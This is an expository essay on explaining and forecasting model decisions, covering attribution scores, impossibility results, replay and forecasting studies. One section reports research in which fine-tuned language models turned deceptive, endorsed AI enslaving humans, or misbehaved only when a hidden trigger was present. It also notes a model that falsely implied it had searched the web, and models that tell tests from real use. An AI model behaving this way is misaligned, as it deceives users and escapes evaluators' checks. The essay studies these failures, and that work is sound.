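*The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of a trial in which 30 per cent of people who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. Ann, who is like the people in the trial, can use these figures to decide whether to take aspirin. If she takes it and recovers, the figures aren't enough to establish whether the aspirin caused her recovery.

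Of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, the aspirin made the difference for the other 18, or 60 per cent of those who recovered. But the 12 might be entirely different people, whom aspirin would have kept from recovering. In that case the aspirin made the difference for all 30. So the probability that aspirin caused Ann's recovery is between 60 and 100 per cent. A bigger trial would make the 30 and the 12 more precise but would not show where in that range the probability lies. The underlying reason, as *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) points out, is that we can observe only one response from each person. Ann took the aspirin, so nobody can observe whether she would have recovered without it.

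Unlike Ann's doctor, a lender with a snapshot can give the same model the same application with and without the flag and see both responses. This helps a great deal with questions about inputs, but not with questions about how the model came to have its weights.

*Why ask Why?*, by Gelman and Imbens, reaches a similar conclusion about backward-looking questions in statistics. They write that some researchers dismiss the search for causes as "cocktail party chatter" because the standard approach cannot in general define the causes of one particular outcome. Gelman and Imbens think the search is worthwhile, but that its answers will take the form of effects of causes. For the refused man, that would mean asking "what would have happened without flag A?" instead of "what caused this?".

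### Dividing the outcome into shares

Many tools for explaining models give each factor a score without determining which factors were causes. The best-known scores come from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

Let v(S) be the outcome when only the factors in the set S are present, and let n be the number of factors. The Shapley value of factor A is

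φ(A) = sum over all sets S without A of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of factors in S. In words, we add the factors one at a time, note how much the outcome changes when A joins, and average over every possible order.

For the two loan rules, let v be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

| Flags present | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
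| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With two flags there are two orders, so

φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Under the "both" rule, flag A scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, because the refusal comes when the second flag arrives. Under the "either" rule, it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, because the refusal comes when the first flag arrives. Flag B also scores ½ under each rule.

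So the man gets the same explanation whichever rule the lender used, but to reverse the refusal he needs to clear only one flag under the "both" rule and both flags under the "either" rule.

The calculation compares him with an applicant who has no flags. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that the meaning of "absent" is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley calculation. If we instead compare him with a population in which half the applicants have each flag, independently of the other, each flag scores ⅜ under the "both" rule and ⅛ under the "either" rule. A reader who knows which comparison the lender made can work backwards from these scores to tell the rules apart.

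Other scores distinguish the two rules more directly. Baier and colleagues describe Hana Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility", which is 1/(k + 1), where k is how many other things would have to change before a factor became decisive. Each flag scores 1 under the "both" rule and ½ under the "either" rule. The scores no longer add up to the outcome, since under the "both" rule they total 2. Someone who wants shares of the blame may find this odd, but the man would find these scores more helpful.

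A score may also mislead readers about the world even when it describes the model accurately. Suppose the lender's debt figures contain processing errors, and another field records the size of each error. A good model will subtract the errors from the figures, so it uses the error field even though the errors have nothing to do with who repays. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods, including Shapley values, that assign importance to such "suppressor" variables. This is a fault only if the reader wanted to know what predicts repayment.

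### When scores are no better than guessing

The two-flag example depends on one choice of comparison. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, prove a result that holds for a very wide range of comparisons. It covers methods with two properties:

- completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data;
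- linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score is what its own function would get alone.

SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose two lenders assess an applicant who earns $48,000. Each lender's model adds points for income to points for everything else, and each gives her 24 points for income, compared with an average of 14 across past applicants. Any complete and linear method must then give her income a score of 24 − 14 = +10 in both models. But as income goes above $48,000, the points rise in the first model and fall in the second. The score depends only on the points at $48,000 and the average across past applicants, so she can't use it to work out what would happen if she earned a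 little more.

The theorem concerns someone who has only the scores and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a given case, for example that a higher income raises the output or that it lowers it. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

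specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ and ½, so using the scores is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to an input at all.

The proof requires that the input can vary continuously around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend it to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but that leaves out simple flags. The proof also requires that the range of possible models include ones that combine the hypothesised behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and the methods give correct answers for them.

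This is a worst-case result. A user who knows nothing more about the model has no guarantee that SHAP will beat a coin flip, though it can still do better on particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse the average case for one very simple family of models, where the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. That is better than chance, but not by enough for a person planning her finances. In their tests on networks trained with real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did about as well as guessing.

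### Rankings that change with retraining

Lenders often give reasons as a ranking, with the most important first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- faithful: if the model relies more on one input than on another, the ranking puts it higher;
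- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced;
- complete: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties (a different meaning from the one Bilodeau and colleagues use).

The proof is four lines long. Suppose training could have produced one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on debt share. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above debt share. If the ranking is also stable, it ranks income above debt share for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

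Nearly all of this depends on the assumption that training could have produced either model. This is a form of model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models differ in how they reach their decisions. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable when training involves chance and the correlated inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the accuracy. Each order of two such inputs then comes up half the time. The inputs in their own example, income and debt share in a credit model, are not interchangeable, so the argument does not show that both orders are equally likely for them. The assumption is still plausible in many real cases. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, found a correlation of only about 0.52 between the attributions for models that differed solely in their random starting point.

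The researchers had a computer check their proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a given lender. They describe earlier work less carefully, writing that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although SHAP has both.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the scores and report ties where the order keeps changing. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce. The woman wants to know about the one model that refused her, so she would do better to give up stability and ask for a ranking that is faithful to that model. The theorem matters more if the lender no longer has that model, because a replacement trained on the same data could be just as accurate and rank her reasons in the opposite order.

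### Several mechanisms, one set of records

Suppose the lender has lost the model but kept a log of every application and verdict. The log contains only applicants with both flags, who were all refused, and applicants with neither, who were all approved. The "both" rule and the "either" rule each fit every entry, and would still do so after a million more entries of the same kind. The verdict on a single applicant with only flag A would show which of the two rules fits.

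A quantity or mechanism is identifiable if the available observations, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Here the rule is not identifiable. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the general argument. Let o stand for everything on record and z for a hidden mechanism. Any account of how the two go together has the form

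p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) is the distribution of the records and q(z | o) is the probability of each mechanism given the records. Adding up over all values of z gives back p(o), whatever q is. So even someone who knew p(o) exactly, from unlimited data, could not use it to choose between one q and another.

They give the example of counts of disease. A thousand recorded cases could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detected a tenth, or 2,000 of which they detected half. We can't find out which by counting cases for longer, but we could by testing a random sample of the population, because that provides a different kind of evidence. Assumptions can also help if we can justify them. A training program that favors simpler models will pick one of several explanations, but as Mukundan and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

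Identifiability also depends on the question. Someone with only the log can predict that the next applicant with both flags will fail, but cannot tell why.

The problem is worse for a system's training, because there is only one training history to observe. The lender whose predictions raised the default rate by raising interest observed default rates of 8.4 and 9.36 per cent in its first two rounds. A recession could have produced the same figures even if the predictions had no effect. Records of more borrowers from the same months would only make the two rates more precise. Further rounds of retraining would help only if the lender could rule out some of the ways the economy might have changed in the meantime. Without such limits, a recession could explain any series of default rates.

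To separate the two explanations, the lender could have charged some randomly chosen borrowers less interest and compared how many defaulted, but it would have had to do this at the time.

The lender can answer part of the question afterwards by retraining the model. If it kept its April records and training program, it can leave out some of the records, retrain, and see whether the woman would have passed. But it can't work out what the records would have been if the March model had approved different people, because those people never borrowed from this lender and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

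### What a replay can settle

These results still allow answers to narrower questions. If the lender still has the version of the model that refused the man, it can remove flag A from his application and run the model again. If the model now approves him, it was using the "both" rule. If it still refuses him, it was using the "either" rule. This single run distinguishes two rules that the Shapley scores could not, and shows whether clearing his missed payment would have been enough for approval.

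Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for models in general. To test whether a model responds to an input, they change the input at random many times and watch the output. If the output never changes faster than some known limit, this method never reports a response that isn't there, and it misses real responses less often with more runs. For example, the question might be whether a 5 per cent change can move the output by more than 1 per cent, in a model whose output changes at most as fast as its inputs. For one input, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting such a response with five runs. For ten inputs that may act together, a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for testing a few suspected factors but not for searching through all of them.

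Some questions can't be answered from the verdicts alone. If the program checks for flag A first and stops when it finds it, rerunning it and seeing only the verdict won't distinguish it from a program that always checks both flags, but a log of which check produced the refusal would. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, suggest drawing up a causal model while designing a system, partly to work out what it will need to log. After an accident, an investigator can enter the known facts in the same model and ask a narrow question, such as whether Alice crashed because she was texting. Kacianka and Pretschner assume that a model good enough for forecasting will also be good for looking back, which won't always be true, as the example of Ann's aspirin shows.

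The person asking must also specify exactly what changes. Raising only the woman's income to $54,000 in a replay still leads to a refusal, but recalculating her debt share as well leads to an approval. The first replay helps explain the model, while the second is closer to what she wants to know.

If the lender overwrote the old version when it retrained, it can't run any of these tests. It can still search its log for someone the old version scored who had only one flag. If there is no such person, the man won't find out whether clearing one flag would have got him the loan.

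## Experiments on forecasting what a trained model will do

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring how often forecasts of a learning system's behaviour fail. Some train a model several times, change one thing, and see how much its behaviour changes. Others make a forecast and check it against what the model later does. Most of the newer experiments use language models, because researchers can train these a little further on a few thousand examples and then question them as often as they like.

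### The same training with different luck

A number called the random seed fixes the weights that a training program starts from and the order in which it goes through the records. Suppose the lender trains two models on the same records with different seeds, and each is wrong about 10 of 100 past borrowers. The models agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same ten people, but disagree about 20 if their errors don't overlap. If the lender trains ten such models and no two are wrong about the same person, each of the 100 borrowers gets a different verdict from one model than from the other nine. All of these models are 90 per cent accurate, so the woman can't learn from the accuracy figure whether her own verdict depends on the seed.

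Two papers from 2020 drew attention to how differently models with similar test scores can behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained models, changing only the random seed. The copies did about equally well on the usual test data but differed on unfamiliar data, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that models of nearly equal accuracy could disagree about many defendants.

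The lender can remove this variation by always using the same seed. Training on the same records with the same software will then normally give the same model, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

Language models add another kind of variation, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even after training has ended. The model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

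Even then the answers can differ, because computers round numbers. In standard arithmetic on a computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy service processes many customers' prompts together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Engineers have written software that adds in the same order however busy the service is, which removes this variation but makes the service slower.

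### The same model with different training data

A change in the training data can alter a model's general character, whereas chance in training usually changes only some of its verdicts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. On questions unrelated to code, the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. If the insecure code appeared in training only alongside a particular trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have noticed nothing.

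Hardly anyone seems to have expected this effect. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no earlier theory that predicted it. His team had also asked people to guess the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and they guessed wrong. Evans called this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but better than asking people afterwards whether they would have predicted it.

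The size of the effect is also hard to forecast. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and that it also appeared in models not yet trained on human preferences. The effect is weaker in some other models. A commenter on the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that attempts with one of the open Qwen models had produced only 4 to 6 per cent misaligned answers, and that the most dramatic results in the original paper depended on questions the researchers had picked.

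A rate of that size may not require bad data. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on two sets of harmless statements of preference, one about aesthetics and one scatological. A judge model then classed 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. The paper cites a rate of 4.0 per cent that other researchers found after training on deliberately misaligned code. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that an auditor who sees 5 per cent misaligned answers can't conclude that the training data were malicious. The result with the trigger is harder to dismiss in this way, because the same model behaved well without the trigger.

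A model's good behaviour before fine-tuning is also a weak guide to its behaviour afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that differed in the text about AI in their original training data. Some were much less misaligned than others at the start, yet all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of fine-tuning known to cause it. A forecast could also be right about the overall rate of misalignment but wrong about what the model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

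Someone reading the insecure code could at least see that it was insecure. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as number sequences that another model generated. A person checking those numbers would find nothing objectionable. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and his co-authors concluded from their own results that the field needs a science that can predict when such effects will occur.

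### Forecasting rates from the training data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make such predictions without training the model. Each layer of a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran the original model on the new training examples and averaged these lists. They then added a multiple of the average to the model's own numbers at every layer while it answered test questions. They used any shift in its answers as the forecast of how training would change them.

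The researchers tried this on datasets that nudge a model towards a favourite animal, leader or place. People and language models had both screened the examples to make sure that none seemed related to the favourite. The results for Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, show how often it named each one, in per cent:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
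| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the change, and the one for New York gets the direction wrong. The model's preference for New York also collapsed after training on ordinary data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. On average the forecasts miss by 40.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 46. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2 per cent of answers would name pandas, but the true figure was 63.4.

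Wang and colleagues compare their method with a keyword search, a language model that reads the training data, and adding random numbers. The keyword search and the language model both forecast 0 per cent for every favourite, so the method detects something that reading the data misses. Forecasting no change is a tougher comparison, particularly for safety. They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four apparently harmless or code-related datasets. By the same calculation, those forecasts missed by 4.0 points on average, while forecasting no change would have missed by 4.2. Secure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8 per cent to 47.9 per cent, and insecure code raised it to 45.4 per cent.

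Another doubt is whether these are really forecasts. The size of the shift depends on the multiple that the researchers add, and they report trying values from 0 to 8 and taking "the best result" as the prediction. Nobody knows before training which value is best. For Reagan, values of 1 and 2 gave forecasts between 15 and 21 per cent, while a value of 3 pushed the model towards nonsense and gave forecasts between 0 and 12 per cent.

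The method's advantage is speed. For pandas, it took about seven and a half minutes on one processor, while training the model took 42 minutes. For a model this small, I expect most developers would wait the 42 minutes.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests the same idea more broadly. Given a model, a training dataset and a type of failure, the forecaster estimates whether that failure will emerge. The test covers 426 such combinations, so a few lucky cases are much less likely to make a method look good.

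### Forecasting rates from one topic to another

Once a developer has fine-tuned a model, an easier question is how far a behaviour learned on one topic will spread to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples and other settings, and measured the same behaviour on topics outside the training data.

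For each pair of topics, the rates followed roughly the same line across models and settings:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe answers to half the medical questions should then give them to 31 per cent of the home-repair questions. If the medical rate is 84 per cent, the home-repair rate should be 62 per cent.

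The lines account for at least 90 per cent of the variation in all 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison, but they were checked on the same data they were fitted to. When the researchers left out one model, fitted the line to the others and forecast the missing one, the typical share of variation explained fell to 67 per cent for unsafe advice and stayed at 94 per cent for flattery. Some models fit badly. In one pair of topics, the slope for the model OLMo was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

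This is the most regular pattern in any of these experiments, but forecasting from it requires a measured rate. The developer has to train the model, suspect that it might give unsafe advice, and test it on one topic before forecasting the others. People who were surprised by the insecure-code experiment would not have known which rate to measure.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe advice generally spread less when they trained only the last three layers of a model than when they trained only the first three. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Standard precautions against overfitting made much less difference. A developer can therefore make it safer to train a model on a narrow topic without being able to explain why its behaviour spreads.

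### Forecasting rates by replaying old conversations

A company about to replace one chat model with another has records of what people ask, which are better than test questions for forecasting how the new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations. The study covers four releases of GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations.

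The usual alternative to replay is to test the new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for which both methods produced a forecast, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. The difficult prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. One reason may be that models can recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and about the same share of replayed ones.

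Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a harder baseline, a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. So replay helps most in categories where the rate is about to change, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are thousands of times more common than others, and even a crude forecast would capture much of that difference.

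The largest error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for when the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers could find out where errors like this came from by changing one thing at a time. Having GPT-5.4 answer its own recent conversations instead of its predecessor's made fairly little difference. The errors came mostly from running the replay in a slightly different environment from the real service, with different software and less realistic tools. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a rare case in which researchers could explain why their forecast failed.

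Williams and colleagues also found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more between weeks within one release than between one release and the next. They caution that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and other settings during those weeks. The cause makes no difference to a user, because the service behaved differently under the same name.

People outside OpenAI can't replay its customers' conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors for misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for other categories.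 Old chats contain few such tasks, so they are a poor guide to the behaviour of models that people increasingly use for them.

Replaying an agent's work is difficult even with private data. An agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage being forecast. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original work. A judge model then did no better than chance at telling the imitation from the real thing.

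### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing a single case. Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2025, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain and test. Instead of counting failures, it measures how close each prompt comes to causing one. If p is the probability of a bad reply to a prompt, then

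risk score = −log(−log p)

A score of −3 means that a prompt has about a two-in-a-billion chance of producing a bad reply. A score of −2 means 0.06 per cent, −1 means 6.6 per cent and 0 means 37 per cent. If one test prompt in 100 scores at least −3 and one in 1,000 scores at least −2, each tenfold step in rarity adds one point. If that pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will score at least 0. A developer could then use a test of 1,000 prompts, none with more than a tiny chance of producing a bad reply, to predict that a rarer prompt will produce one more than a third of the time.

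The method's forecasts depend on the pattern continuing. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all eleven. Random error can't easily explain this, since it tends to make such forecasts too high. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast.

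They give two reasons why forecasts come out too low. The scores of the riskiest prompts may rise faster than linearly, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set happened to lack. No analysis of the test results can fix the second problem if the model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about its behaviour on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large remainder, forecast the worst cases in the remainder, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. On the toxic prompts, a version of this method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by more than two thirds. It also improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not been trained on. The models they trained had at most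 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the benefit would extend to types of prompt missing from both the training and the test set.

### Asking the model what it would do

A cheaper idea is to ask the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine models from six companies, three of which they ran both with and without extra reasoning. They measured how each one behaved in nine sets of tests, for instance how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and asked it to forecast the rate in each situation. They then calculated how well the forecasts tracked the real rates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

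| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models knew something about how AI systems behave but almost nothing specific to themselves. Each model's forecasts fitted the other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. The larger models were not detectably better at this, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement. When forecasting harmful behaviour from a description, models consistently gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a difference of 15 percentage points.

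Training can teach a model to forecast its own behaviour, up to a point. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at forecasting the behaviour in those records. But the fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so the forecasts partly described their old behaviour. The woman's explanation in March also went out of date because of retraining, though the lender retrained for other reasons.

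### Forecasting a single answer

All of these forecasts are about rates. Someone who knows that the lender will refuse exactly 35 per cent of applicants, but knows nothing about the individual applicants, can do no better than forecast approval for everyone and be wrong 35 per cent of the time.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) forecast individual answers from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Those steps are often not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, so reading them can mislead a forecast. They therefore trained a second model, called a Behavior Forecaster, to find patterns in the steps without having to understand them as English. It starts as a copy of the model it forecasts.

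The forecaster uses one run of the model to estimate how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again, and how much less likely that answer would be if each part of the prompt were removed. To train and score the forecaster, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second estimate, ten times on each version of the prompt with a part removed. The questions were mathematical, factual or logical.

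For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, the forecaster's estimates of whether an answer would recur had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real results. (A rank correlation is 1 if the forecasts put all the cases in the right order.) Two much larger models that read the same steps, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.27 and 0.22. The gap was smaller when predicting the effect of removing parts of the prompt, where the forecaster scored 0.65 and the larger models scored 0.52 and 0.42.

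The forecaster did less well on unfamiliar material. For another model, OLMo-3-7B, the researchers trained the forecaster on two of the three kinds of question and tested it on the third. When the third kind was logical puzzles, its forecasts of whether an answer would recur had almost no correlation with the results (0.005) until it had some further training on puzzles.

Forecasts of single answers have improved in one clear sense, since a small trained forecaster beats a large model that only reads the reasoning. Forecasts of average rates have also improved. Replay beats the older tests, though in OpenAI's own trial it did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The scores can't be compared directly, because one kind of study tests forecasts of how often something will happen across many users and the other tests forecasts of what will happen again in a single case.

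The Behavior Forecaster also has an advantage over the woman, because it is given one of the model's answers before it makes its forecast. When Levy and colleagues gave it only the prompt, which is all anyone has before a decision, the correlation for repeated answers fell from 0.57 to 0.35 for OLMo. Even that version had learned from many runs of an unchanged model, so a lender that retrained its model in April would have to collect new runs before relying on the forecasts again.

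## Experiments that compare reconstructed explanations with known causes

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting to see what the model does. An explanation of a past decision is harder to check, because it has to identify what caused an outcome everyone already knows. If the lender tells the woman it refused her because of her debts, a loan officer can judge whether that sounds sensible, but the model may have refused her for some other reason.

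An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising. People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but to judge faithfulness they need to know the real cause from some other source.

Checking a reconstructed explanation requires knowing what caused the decision, and nobody knows that for an ordinary lending model. Researchers therefore build small models by hand, train larger ones to react to a word they have planted, or change one thing about an existing model and run it again.

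Testers who know the cause of a decision can still disagree about what counts as matching it. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one warning flag, and an explanation for the man with two flags names only flag A. If a tester keeps flag A and removes everything else, the lender still refuses, so flag A was enough and the explanation passes. If the tester removes only flag A, the lender still refuses because of flag B, so the explanation fails. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that measures in current use can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

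### Scores for each input

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for scoring the inputs to a single decision. To explain the woman's refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of her application and runs each through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to her real application counting most, and reports the weights. SHAP estimates Shapley values. Trying every combination of inputs would take too long, so a common version, KernelSHAP, tries a random sample of combinations and fills in the missing inputs with reference values, often from other applicants.

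LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME estimates the effect of a small change in an input, while SHAP estimates the effect of an applicant's difference from the average. The lender's May scorecard adds 0.4 points for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts 0.9 for each percentage point of debt share. If LIME doesn't rescale the inputs, it will report those weights, and debt will look more important. If the average applicant earns $60,000 and has a debt share of 25 per cent, SHAP will give the woman's income a score of −4.8 and her debt share −4.5, so income will look more important.

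For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools, and 21 had seen the tools disagree about the same decision. One recalled a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network that rated defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images, with a correlation of 0.90.

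Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Newer tests still find that explanation methods disagree. In the credit-risk models that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines, SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but LIME ranks home ownership first and SHAP ranks it eleventh. A lender that gave applicants only the main reason would therefore give a different one depending on which method it used.

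Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods are meant to calculate the same quantity, which they often aren't. Some disagreement is also noise, because LIME and KernelSHAP both sample at random, so a second run on the same application gives somewhat different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced each person's exact age with a typical value for their age group and measured how much the score for age changed. The change was larger than the method's own noise in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME. Replacing the ages reversed at most 5.8 per cent of the decisions, yet most people got a materially different SHAP score. The rankings of the inputs barely changed.

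A simple way to check whether the scores are faithful is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the decision changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this with six models that predict how a shipment will travel. Removing the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest changed 22.5 per cent of predictions, and removing LIME's top five changed 17.8 per cent. Removing five random inputs changed 5.2 per cent. The scores clearly contain information about the models, but more than three quarters of predictions did not change when their supposed main causes were removed.

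Removal tests can also mislead, because a model may never have seen an application with the income missing. Its response may then reflect how it handles strange applications rather than how much income mattered. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this objection to SHAP too, since it also works by removing inputs.

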